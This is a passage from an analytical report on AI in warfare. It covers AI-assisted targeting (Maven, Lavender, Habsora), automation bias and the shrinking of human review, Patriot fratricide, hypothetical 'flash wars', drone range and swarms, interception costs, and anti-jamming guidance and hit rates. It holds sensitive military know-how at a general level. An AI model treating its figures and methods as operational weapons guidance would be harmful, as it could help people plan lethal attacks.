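Supporters of Maven argue that software does the tedious work and leaves people free to think. CSIS goes further and claims that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, because people can review the AI's labels quickly and see all the data in one place.

Cukor's percentages show how this could work. Suppose an analyst used to spend 100 minutes on each target, 97 of them collecting data and three analysing it. If software collects the data instantly and nothing else changes, the analyst has 100 minutes to analyse each target. Even if the commander demands ten times as many targets, ten minutes remain for each, more than three times as long as before. But if the commander keeps the same number of targets and cuts the staff from 2,000 to 20, each target gets one minute of human analysis, a third of what it got before.

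The argument is right about what the software makes possible, but commanders and ministers decide how to use the time it saves. Before the Iran war, the Pentagon was cutting the staff who could have used that time to check targets. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that assess the risk to civilians, and people with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that headcount across several teams fell by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine in recent years.

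This is weaker evidence against Maven than it seems. The reports attribute the cuts to Hegseth and don't link them to the software, and nobody knows whether a review would have caught the error. A well-staffed headquarters could use the same system more carefully. But nobody used the hours Maven saved on making lists to look at a satellite image that showed a football pitch.

The supporters' best evidence comes from after the strike. Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. Software should do this well, since it can compare thousands of old entries with recent images much faster than any team. But it can only use the information it has access to, and the analyst's note from 2019 was in a separate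 system.

A better checking tool may also lead people to check less. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without testing it. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, fears that approval of targets could become "a mere formality". An assessor can look for signs of this in a headquarters' records, which should show how many minutes reviewers spent on each target and how many targets they rejected. If the number of targets has risen tenfold and reviewers now reject almost none, either the target lists have become very accurate or the reviewers have stopped checking them.

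### Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

The Israeli military dealt with the same bottleneck earlier. It used Habsora, or "the Gospel", to recommend buildings and other structures for attack, and Lavender to score people. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, said in an interview that it used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. He added that Israel attacked about half of them. Finding targets therefore no longer limited the number of attacks.

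Israel struck about four times as many targets per day early in the war that began in 2023 as it did in the 2014 war. In November 2023 the Israeli military reported striking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014 it struck between 5,000 and 6,000, or roughly 110 a day.

Deaths rose faster than attacks. About 2,200 Palestinians died in the 2014 war, or 43 a day. Gaza's health ministry counted about 11,000 deaths in the first 35 days of the later war, or about 315 a day, roughly seven times the 2014 rate. On these figures, average deaths per attack rose from roughly 0.4 to 0.7, though both tolls include fighters, and some people died in ways other than air strikes. Better targeting software, used with the same care, should have lowered deaths per attack.

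The change in harm per attack probably has more to do with policy than with software. Israel's aims were much wider after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and although software could supply names quickly, officers decided how many bystanders' deaths to accept. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, in an investigation published in April 2024, that early in the war the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for a single junior fighter.

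The same investigation provides the best available evidence on how people check targets under pressure. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and that they knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man. At that rate, 20 people could approve all 37,000 names in a single 12-hour shift. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of those approvals would be mistakes.

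The Israeli military disputes this account. It says that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement without the review records. The officers' account suggests that reviews can be much shorter than the 14 minutes in the earlier calculation. Reviewers who have 14 minutes may still spend only 20 seconds on each target if their commanders want more targets.

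### When machines react to machines

The last way to remove the review bottleneck is to skip the review. Air-defence crews on land and on warships did something close to this long before Maven.

The American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can classify an object on its radar and fire with very little human input. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait for an anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both men on board. The British Ministry of Defence found that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, that the Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the Patriot crew had incomplete communications. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path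 would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

Soon afterwards a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot's instruments warned him of a threat, and he fired a missile that destroyed the radar but hurt nobody. In early April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who studies autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the system displayed an incoming missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

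All of these were accidents between allies, who could telephone each other afterwards. The F-16 case is the closest to a chain reaction, since a machine's mistake led to an attack within moments. It ended there because both sides belonged to the same coalition.

Scharre uses the stock market's "flash crash" to explain how a longer chain might develop between enemies. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to the US market regulators' joint report, an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate tied to recent trading volume. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and began to sell them rapidly to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts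 while buying only about 200 more than they sold. Each program was following its rules. Prices began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war". Suppose two rivals patrol the same waters with armed drones that may return fire without asking anyone. One drone misreads a manoeuvre or a radar signal as an attack and shoots. The other side's drones respond as their programmers instructed, the first side's remaining drones respond to that, and ships nearby join in before an officer on either side understands what is happening. Neither side could have tested this beforehand, because each keeps its rules secret from the other. (Speed might also give each side a reason to shoot first, which is a separate danger.)

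The analogy is imperfect. An exchange can halt all trading at once, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of the worst trades of 2010 afterwards. Nobody can halt two navies in the same way or reverse the sinking of a ship. But trades take thousandths of a second, while drones and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, and each side eventually runs out of weapons within range. That gives people more time to intervene than the traders had. A flash war is therefore most plausible where opposing weapons operate very close together, or in cyberattacks, where no weapon has to physically travel to its target.

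As officials describe its use in Iran, Maven could not start a flash war on its own because a person approves each strike. But if officers on two rival sides approved a machine's recommendations within seconds, the two sides would be closer to a flash war than their formal procedures imply. Weapons that choose targets using onboard software would remove even that short delay.

There is no publicly known case of a flash war, or even of a smaller battle that automated weapons on opposing sides started by reacting to each other. That is only mildly reassuring, because few rivals have yet stationed near each other large numbers of weapons that can fire without approval. Governments might also keep a brief exchange secret, especially if they had stopped it.

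## Reach: longer range, greater numbers and more users

AI plays a different part in each of the three kinds of reach (distance, number and users), and much of the growth so far has needed little or no AI.

### Range, payload and price

An aircraft of a given size can lift only a limited weight, so every kilogram of fuel or battery leaves a kilogram less for the warhead. A designer who wants more range with the same warhead has to build a bigger aircraft, which costs more and is easier to spot. Flying slowly is the cheapest way to cover a long distance.

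| Weapon | Typical range | Payload | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack quadcopter | 5–15 km | Small | $200–1,000 |
| Mid-range strike drone | 30–200 km | Up to tens of kilograms | Thousands of dollars for the cheaper types |
| Shahed-type drone | Up to 2,000 km | 40 kg | $20,000–70,000 |
| Cruise missile | Often over 1,000 km | Usually hundreds of kilograms | Often over $1 million |

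The Shahed is an Iranian one-way attack drone that carries a warhead and explodes on impact. Russia builds its own version, the Geran. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* puts the price at about $35,000, which is within the range of estimates Bendett gave at the CSIS event on the drone war. Gregory Allen, who hosted the event, recalled that 20 or 25 years ago a fairly accurate missile with a range of 1,500 kilometres cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

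Drones only partly replace missiles. RAND, a US research organisation, points out that cruise missiles still deliver larger payloads at higher speeds, while drones can circle over an area cheaply. At around 180 kilometres an hour, a propeller-driven Shahed takes about 11 hours to fly 2,000 kilometres, so at that range it suits fixed targets such as power stations rather than convoys, which will have moved by the time it arrives.

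### How deep the attacks go in Ukraine and Russia

Soldiers in Ukraine call the strip along the front where drones attack almost anything that moves the "kill zone". It was about 5 to 10 kilometres deep at first, according to The Strategist's *Beyond the front line* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine’s Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) put it at 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line in May 2026. In October, NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) gave 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) on either side. A commentator in Focus' *Килл-зона до 100 километров и роботизация*, a Ukrainian article from December, put it at 20 to 40 kilometres or more.

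The Institute for the Study of War defines the zone as the area where drones pose an elevated risk, while the Focus commentator defines it as the area where they are almost certain to hit. The exact growth is therefore uncertain, but the zone has clearly become much deeper. On a 1,100-kilometre front, deepening it from 5–10 to 15–25 kilometres on each side would increase the area under constant attack from 11,000–22,000 to 33,000–55,000 square kilometres.

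Deaths need not grow in proportion to the depth of the zone that drones can reach, because both armies have thinned out their troops. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told NPR that in many places Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile of front. A Ukrainian officer described a group that needed four hours to walk one kilometre because it had to hide from each passing drone. But a deeper zone exposes drivers, medics and repair crews who used to work in relative safety.

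Behind the kill zone, Ukraine now uses mid-range drones against depots, command posts and supply roads. The Institute for the Study of War cites footage from May 2026 of strikes on at least 35 Russian trucks and other vehicles near highways, and Russian sources reported attacks more than 160 kilometres from the front. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, says that drones such as the Hornet use AI guidance to home in semi-autonomously on targets. This guidance increases the drones' useful range, because trucks move and the operator may be 100 kilometres away.

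The pace of these strikes is hard to establish. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's long-range strikes against Russia are growing in scale and reach* (2026) reports the Institute for the Study of War's counts of at least 210 mid-range strikes in May and 145 by 23 June. The daily rate fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.3, despite the headline. But strikes on Russian oil facilities increased, from 18 in April to 33 in May and 28 in the first 23 days of June. The French analyst Clément Molin has a higher count, having verified at least 500 strikes on trucks and transport vehicles between 1 May and 18 June, or about ten a day.

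A drone's useful range also depends on the air defences it faces. Ukraine spent the winter attacking Russian radars and air-defence launchers, which let later drones fly deeper. Its strikes far inside Russia also helped by forcing Russia to move air defences away from the front, as Justin Bronk of RUSI explained in The Independent's *How Ukraine’s new drone tactics are causing chaos for the Russian army* (2026).

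The longest ranges claimed for drones have exceeded the distances of reported strikes. In May 2025 Bondar relayed Zelensky's claim that Ukrainian drones could fly up to 3,000 kilometres. In June 2026 he said that new drones had hit targets up to 2,070 kilometres away and would soon reach 3,000. In September a Ukrainian strike hit a gas plant in Russia's Arctic region, 1,700 miles (about 2,700 kilometres) from the border, according to *Ukraine Carried Out Its Deepest Drone Strike On Russia Ever* (Altman, 2026).

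On 11 November 2026 drones attacked Omsk, a Siberian city 2,500 kilometres from Ukraine, for more than eight hours. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian SOF strike Omsk oil refinery for third time* reports the Ukrainian special forces' claim that their drones flew nearly 3,000 kilometres and hit Russia's largest refinery. The Kyiv Independent could not verify the damage that day, though analysts confirmed a fire near the site (*Russia's largest oil refinery slammed by drones in 8-hour attack*, 2026). The refinery makes about a sixth of Russia's petrol and diesel. According to the special forces, their first strike, in July, stopped all processing at the refinery. They attacked it again in October and November, which suggests that Russia had repaired at least some of it.

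*Precise mass in action*, Plichta's peer-reviewed study of Ukraine's one-way attack drones from June 2022 to January 2025, finds that they imposed severe costs on Russia even though air defences could shoot them down. This is good evidence that reach can cause economic damage far from the front, but much weaker evidence about deaths, since a refinery fire may kill nobody.

### Iran's drones and the Gulf

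In 2026, Iran launched thousands of one-way attack drones at US bases and embassies, Israel and other countries in the region, according to Asia Times. The Week's *A killer robot revolution* reports that the drones damaged energy infrastructure in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike on a base in Kuwait killed six US service members. The drones also helped Iran gain partial control of the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Gulf.

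The drones clearly helped carry the war into these countries, but probably because of their numbers rather than their range. Iran already had ballistic missiles that could cross the Gulf, and some of the countries it attacked hosted US forces. Cheap drones let Iran attack many places repeatedly without using up those missiles.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* reports that the first American attacks included LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from the Shahed.

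### The pilot limit

Most small attack drones need a pilot for the whole flight, so the number of trained pilots limits how many a force can fly. If 100 pilots each work a ten-hour shift and each flight takes a pilot 30 minutes, they can make at most 2,000 flights a day. If software flies the outward journey and a pilot takes over for only the last six minutes, the same pilots could make 10,000.

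The force would probably run into another limit first, such as the number of launch crews, because soldiers would still have to load the catapult even if software replaced the pilot. Berliner Morgenpost's *Ukraine* describes a team of soldiers preparing a single mid-range drone at night, with a commander, a catapult specialist and other assigned roles. The team feared that Russian reconnaissance drones would find them.

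Skilled operators are scarce on both sides. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including civilian ones. The Institute for the Study of War thinks that rapid expansion has probably lowered the quality of Rubikon, Russia's elite drone organisation, and that Ukraine weakened it further by hunting its operators from at least August 2025. The Irish Times' *Can Ukraine break the deadlock at the front?* (2026) describes Ukrainian assault regiments that now attack Russian drone teams before advancing.

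An army can avoid the pilot limit without AI if its targets stay still. A Shahed can fly to coordinates entered before launch, so Russia can send several hundred in one attack. Software becomes more useful when the target moves, when jamming cuts the link, or when several drones have to divide up a job.

### Swarms in use and swarms in prospect

In a swarm, drones share information and adjust to one another, so one person can direct the group. Several hundred drones flying separately to fixed coordinates are a salvo, even if they look like a swarm. A Ukrainian "mothership" drone carries up to six small attack drones and relays their radio signals, but these drones form a swarm only if software also coordinates them.

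The best evidence of drones coordinating in combat involves small groups. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves.

Russia may have gone further with the V2U, a drone that Bondar considers likely to be fully autonomous. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no components for contact with an operator, but enough computing power to run image-recognition software. The drones also appeared to use visual markings to coordinate in groups. Bondar calls this "swarm-like", a suitably cautious term because drones can recognise and follow one another without dividing up targets or changing the plan when one crashes.

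Large swarms that carry out complex attacks by themselves are still a forecast. The Week cites experts who expect them soon, and a Ukrainian colonel who thinks that in a few years "we will be living in a Terminator movie". An assessor should ask any developer how many drones flew together, how many people controlled them, and what happened when drones were lost or the links between them failed.

Like faster targeting software, even a modest swarm can leave people less time to check each attack. Requiring a pilot for each attack limits the number of attacks, but it also guarantees that somebody is watching each one.

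### Whether numbers can beat quality

American planners use the term "affordable mass" for large numbers of weapons that are cheap enough to lose. Benitez (2026) writes in *From Slogan to Standard* that the term entered public defence debate in 2021, and argues that the Pentagon needs to define it properly. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses "precise mass" for cheap weapons that are also accurate.

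The most detailed argument for mass comes from a RAND report, Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes its central example, in which 300 excellent autonomous fighters meet 950 cheaper ones. Each of the better aircraft is nine times as lethal. The report uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War, in which:

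**Fighting strength = quality × number²**

The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. The better aircraft have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the cheaper ones have 1 × 950², or 902,500. If both sides fight to the end, the cheaper force wins, losing about 650 aircraft and keeping about 300.

Lower prices could let militaries buy more aircraft for the same money. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

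The cheaper swarm wins "every time", as ScienceBlog puts it, only under the model's assumptions. The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy aircraft. If they meet in a series of one-on-one fights, strength is quality × number, so the force with better aircraft has a strength of 2,700 against 950 and wins easily. Cheap drones with short-range sensors, or drones that arrive a few at a time, might fight much more like this. Coordination software matters because it can bring many drones to the same place at the same moment, as the square law requires.

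The model also concerns combat between aircraft, and it doesn't show how mass affects a war as a whole. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, also from RAND, think that large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems could help the US deter as well as defeat a stronger opponent. They add that the Pentagon would first have to change its training, personnel, facilities and much else, which would be harder than buying the drones.

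### What it costs to shoot down a cheap drone

A $35,000 Shahed costs far less than the missiles that defenders sometimes fire at it. The Week prices interceptors for the American Patriot and THAAD systems at $4 million to $12 million. A $4 million interceptor costs about 114 times as much as the drone, or 57 to 200 times as much across Bendett's range of Shahed prices. A crew that fires two missiles to be safe doubles the ratio.

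The price per shot doesn't account for how often drones miss or the value of what the defender protects. CSIS estimates that less than 10 per cent of Shaheds hit their targets, so Russia pays at least $350,000 per hit. For the defender, firing a $4 million missile makes financial sense to protect a $50 million transformer station but not a $1 million warehouse, though people's lives should not be weighed this way.

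Suppose an attacker sends 100 Shahed drones for $3.5 million, and every drone that gets through destroys its target. Interceptor missiles cost $4 million each and stop 90 per cent of the drones. Interceptor drones cost $5,000 each but are less reliable, so the defender launches two at each Shahed and stops 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, except for the prices of the Shahed and the missile.

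| Defence | Spent on interceptors | Total cost if each target is worth $1 million | Total cost if each target is worth $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $5,000 million |
| Expensive interceptors only | $400 million | $410 million | $900 million |
| Cheap interceptors only | $1 million | $21 million | $1,001 million |
| Cheap ones first, then expensive ones for the drones that get through | $81 million | $83 million | $181 million |

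For cheap targets, the expensive missiles cost four times as much as letting every drone hit. For valuable targets, they save more than $4 billion and are a better choice than the cheap interceptors, because stopping an extra ten drones is worth $500 million. Using both is best when the targets are valuable. The defender's total cost, including damage, is then about $50 for every dollar the attacker spent, but the defender still has good reason to use both.

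Cheap interceptors already in use in Ukraine have shown promising results, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *A Cost Too High to Protect the Sky* (2026). If they keep working, the ratio of 1 to 114 will become a poor guide to the balance between drones and defences. Attackers will respond. Russia has already fitted some Shaheds with jet engines, which makes them harder for slow interceptors to catch.

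The number of interceptors a defender has in stock may matter more than how many it can afford. The Week reports that waves of Iranian drones badly depleted American supplies of Patriot and THAAD interceptors. If a country has 400 such missiles and fires 100 a day, it runs out in four days, even if it could afford thousands. After that, ballistic missiles, which small interceptor drones can't stop, have a much better chance of getting through. Cheap drones can increase the harm done by other weapons even when defenders shoot down nearly all of them.

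### Smaller states and armed groups

Ukraine had no real drone industry when Russia invaded in 2022, and Iran has used cheap drones against the world's strongest military. Armed groups have gained reach by getting weapons from a state or adapting civilian products.

Iran has supplied allied groups with drones since 2004, according to C-UAS Hub's *Think tank warns US is unprepared for mass drone threats*, which summarises a report by the Center for a New American Security. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, used long-range drones against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates years before the 2026 war.

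Drones attacked Port Sudan, then the seat of Sudan's army-led government, for several days in May 2025. The city had escaped such attacks for two years. The army blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group it is fighting, whose nearest positions were hundreds of kilometres away. Kempkey and colleagues count six outside states involved in the war, and a group with foreign backers can get long-range weapons more easily than one that must build its own.

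In the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM began dropping explosives from small, cheap commercial drones in Mali in 2023 and later did so in Burkina Faso. Such drones fly only a few kilometres, but they let fighters without an air force attack an army post from above.

The clearest yearly figures come from Mexico, where Kempkey and colleagues report 5 drone attacks by cartels in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. If attacks continued at the same rate in the second half of 2023, they rose about a hundredfold in three years. The counts don't show how many people each attack hurt, and some of the early increase may reflect better reporting. But better reporting alone would not easily explain why the counts more than doubled from 2021 to 2022 and were on course to do so again in 2023.

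Reports later emerged that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, but that training can't explain the earlier growth. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that what has spread so far is human skill, not knowledge of AI.

The same is broadly true of the other armed groups. A fighter who drops a grenade from a shop-bought quadcopter relies on its stabilisation software but finds the target himself. A long-range drone aimed at an airport needs coordinates. AI could help these groups a lot, since terminal guidance would reduce the skill they need and make jamming less effective against their drones. So far, though, a policy that controlled only military AI would have missed most of this spread.

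Dima Putiata, who commanded 26 Ukrainian drone crews until May 2026, told NPR that drones had made it "much cheaper than it used to be to have a war". Drones may have lowered the price of an attack, but it is harder to show that cheaper attacks lead to more wars, because armed groups also need recruits, money and a reason to fight.

### From longer reach to a wider war

Many places within a drone's range will never be attacked. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* examined reports of damage in Ukraine from 2023 to early 2026. Shahed-type drones can reach the whole country, but the damage was concentrated near the front, in the south, in large cities, and in regions with ports, industry or power facilities. Russia's choice of targets affected where the damage fell more than the drones' maximum range did.

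Longer range also adds little if the attacker doesn't know where the target is. The locations of refineries and power stations are public, but a mobile radar 150 kilometres behind the front has to be found, and the attacker has to know where it is when the drone arrives. Defenders can exploit this even if they can't shoot the drone down. RAND's report proposes software that would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements to overwhelm an enemy's search for targets. A force that has doubled the range of its drones may then waste many of them on decoys such as inflatable launchers.

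Defenders also adapt in simpler ways, such as dispersing depots, driving at different times, putting cages on vehicles and attacking drone crews. In May 2026 the Russian-installed governor of occupied Kherson restricted civilian trucks on a main supply road after Ukrainian drones began hitting it. The Institute for the Study of War expects Ukraine's advantage to last only until Russian innovation catches up. Adaptation can reduce the harm, but it can also spread it, for example when a force moves its depots into towns.

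An assessor can look for changes in who and what is attacked, and then ask whether another weapon would have caused the same changes.

| Sign that a war has widened | Example | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Regular attacks on a new class of target | Moving supply trucks more than 100 km behind the Russian front | Missiles could already hit the depots that the trucks serve |
| Attacks on countries outside the original fight | Energy sites in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Iran's missiles could already reach them, and a country under attack may choose not to fight |
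| Repeated attacks on a place that used to be safe | Port Sudan in 2025, Omsk in 2026 | The attacker may have had the range earlier but held back |
| Air defences or civilian traffic moved far from the front | Russia's dispersal of air defences, the truck restrictions in Kherson | Governments sometimes react to a threat that never materialises |

A record distance proves little by itself. A single drone flight to the Arctic gives little reason to expect another, but three attacks on Omsk in just over four months give the city's residents and the Russian air-defence command reason to expect a fourth.

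## Durability: weapons that keep working when jammed or damaged

A fast, long-range drone does no harm if it loses contact with its pilot on the way and crashes. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports statistics he kept during six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas. Russian jamming brought down 31 per cent of the team's flights, while 43 per cent hit the intended target and exploded. Engineers on both sides have spent much of the war trying to prevent such losses to jamming.

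### Jamming stops both sides

Small piloted drones spread quickly after 2022 because they were easy to assemble and adapt to many jobs. Both armies responded with jammers. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, March 2025) distinguishes portable jammers, which protect a few hundred metres around a valuable vehicle or gun, from large ones that disrupt a much wider area.

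Jamming also hurts the side that does it. When Ukrainian units switched on their jammers, Jajcay's team sometimes could not fly for hours. About 3 per cent of the team's flights failed because nobody had warned it about the jamming. Infantry with portable jammers often turned them on when they heard a drone, without checking whose it was. Russian drones could not fly through Russian jamming either.

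Heavy jamming therefore caused pauses in the drone fighting, and a weapon unaffected by jamming removes those pauses. This is probably the most direct way durability can increase a war's intensity. The effect may be modest where other weapons can do the same work. Most of Jajcay's flights were against targets that a mortar or a bomb-dropping drone had already hit, and he could not remember attacking anything beyond the range of mortars.

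### From new frequencies to onboard software

The obvious way to resist jamming was to change the radio, so that a drone could use a frequency the enemy's jammers didn't cover or switch frequencies during flight. In 2022, an older drone from the American company Skydio, which used fixed frequencies, failed under Russian jamming and damaged the company's reputation in Ukraine. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times over the next two years while they developed a replacement.

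Such fixes don't last, because jammers can change too. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* reports that the Estonian company KrattWorks sent its first surveillance drones to Ukraine in mid-2022 and expected to redesign them after about six months, but they were obsolete within three.

A fibre-optic drone has no radio signal to jam, because it unwinds a thin cable behind it that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Guiding a weapon by wire is a decades-old idea. Russia used fibre-optic drones on a large scale from mid-2024, while its developers were still struggling with software that could steer a drone by camera. A Ukrainian commander sums up the result in the title of Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*.

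The cable can snag on obstacles, and it may tangle if the pilot circles a target or doubles back. Several pilots told Jajcay that they resisted using such drones. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool used to cost about $300 and now costs about $2,500, roughly seven times the price of a cheap radio-controlled drone. Both armies import most of their cable from China, but Russia depends on it more.

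Terminal guidance keeps a drone on course if the link fails after the pilot has locked on to a target. Basic versions follow a patch of the camera image, while better ones recognise the object and can keep track of it when it drives through a shadow. The pilot still needs the link until the drone is close enough to see the target. A Ukrainian manufacturer complained in 2024 that Russian jammers along the front line cut the link soon after launch, before the software could help.

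| Answer to jamming | How long the pilot can stay in contact | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New or changing frequencies | Until a jammer covers them | Engineers must keep redesigning the radio |
| Fibre-optic cable | Until impact, if the cable holds | Cable is heavy, can snag and has become expensive |
| Terminal guidance | At least until the pilot picks a target | The drone must first get within sight of the target |
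| Software that also picks the target | Possibly only until launch | Nobody may be able to check or stop the attack |

### The claimed rise in hit rates

CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, and that crews often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent, since a hit rate of 12 per cent means about eight drones per hit.

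However, the study relies on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, not on a controlled trial. Manufacturers benefit from reporting high numbers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells guidance modules for about $70 each, claims a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent, in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*. His figures are preliminary and come from one brigade that uses his products. Bondar told the same newspaper that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

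The size of the improvement depends on how skilled the pilots already were. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. If the best crews received the first modules, a success rate of 75 per cent would be only 1.5 to 2.5 times their previous rate.

The success rate also depends on which failures count. Jajcay's 43 per cent leaves out missions that his team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Including them lowers the rate to between 20 and 30 per cent. A quarter of the drones he saw had a fault that prevented take-off. A manufacturer who starts counting when the pilot locks on to a target would leave out all of these failures, along with every drone that crashed on the way.

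Jajcay's figures also give a rough estimate of how much jamming alone lowered his team's hit rate. If the 31 per cent of flights lost to Russian jammers had instead hit as often as the other 69 per cent, the rate would have been 43 ÷ 69, or about 62 per cent. That would have been a big improvement on the actual 43 per cent, but not a fourfold one.

Terminal guidance could do better than 62 per cent because it also helps when radio contact fades as a drone descends behind a hill or a building, when the pilot's video arrives two or three seconds late, and when tired people make mistakes. But it doesn't help with dud warheads, and in about 10 per cent of the team's flights the drone reached the target and failed to explode.

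Some developers were far less impressed than the ones CSIS spoke to. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw", according to the Institute for the Study of War. He said it usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones but performed poorly on the quadcopters used near the front, which had trouble following moving targets. Pavlov and Hunder also report that industry figures think the software often needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions.

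Terminal guidance probably raises hit rates, and by a lot for inexperienced pilots under heavy jamming. A rise to 70 or 80 per cent across a whole army remains unproven.

### What a higher hit rate would change

If every drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, and one drone's failure doesn't make another's more likely, then:

**Average number of drones per hit = 1 ÷ p**

**Chance of at least one hit with n drones = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

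| Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for at least a 90% chance of a hit | Hits from 1,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (middle of the claimed old range) | 6.7 | 15 | 150 |
| 43% (Jajcay's team) | 2.3 | 5 | 430 |
| 62% (his team without Russian jamming) | 1.6 | 3 | 620 |
| 75% (middle of the claimed new range) | 1.3 | 2 | 750 |

A commander who wants to be fairly sure of a hit therefore needs 15 drones at the old hit rate but only two at the new one. This drop is larger than the fivefold rise in the hit rate suggests, because unreliable weapons require many spares.

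Drones often fail together. Suppose that jammers are on half the time, and that a drone hits 30 per cent of the time when they are off and never when they are on. The average hit rate is 15 per cent. If a crew launches 15 drones at once, its chance of at least one hit is just under 50 per cent, because half the time every drone fails. If the drones failed independently, the chance would be 91 per cent. Guided drones can fail together too. If one drone's software mistakes a decoy for a tank, a second drone running the same software will probably do the same.

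In the calculation of total harm, if each flight counts as an attack, a higher hit rate increases the harm per attack. The effect on the number of attacks is less certain, because an army could make the same number of hits with a fifth of the drones, or launch as many drones as before and make five times as many hits. An army short of drones and facing constant assaults has little reason to fly fewer of them. But it will eventually run out of worthwhile targets. Jajcay's second strikes on targets that others had already hit suggest that some units reached that point even with ordinary drones.

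When only some of an army's drones have guidance, its total hits rise by a smaller factor than the hit rate of each guided drone. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* predicted a twelvefold increase in "killing power" if half of Ukraine's drones had guidance and those drones were three or four times as likely to hit. But if half the drones become four times as likely to hit and the rest don't change, total hits rise to only two and a half times the original number. A twelvefold increase would also require almost five times as many drones.

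The number of drones did grow, and the Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian production of small attack drones at 4.5 million in 2025. At a hit rate of 75 per cent, the 200,000 or more that Ukraine used each month would have made at least 150,000 hits. Brovdi claimed about one Russian soldier hit for every ten flights in December 2025, a far lower rate. The comparison is loose, because his total may include surveillance flights and many drones attack vehicles or empty positions, but it gives little support to the idea that most Ukrainian drones had a 75 per cent hit rate.

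### How common guided drones have become

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million it ordered that year. Bondar cautioned that the true number might be much higher, and estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have guidance.

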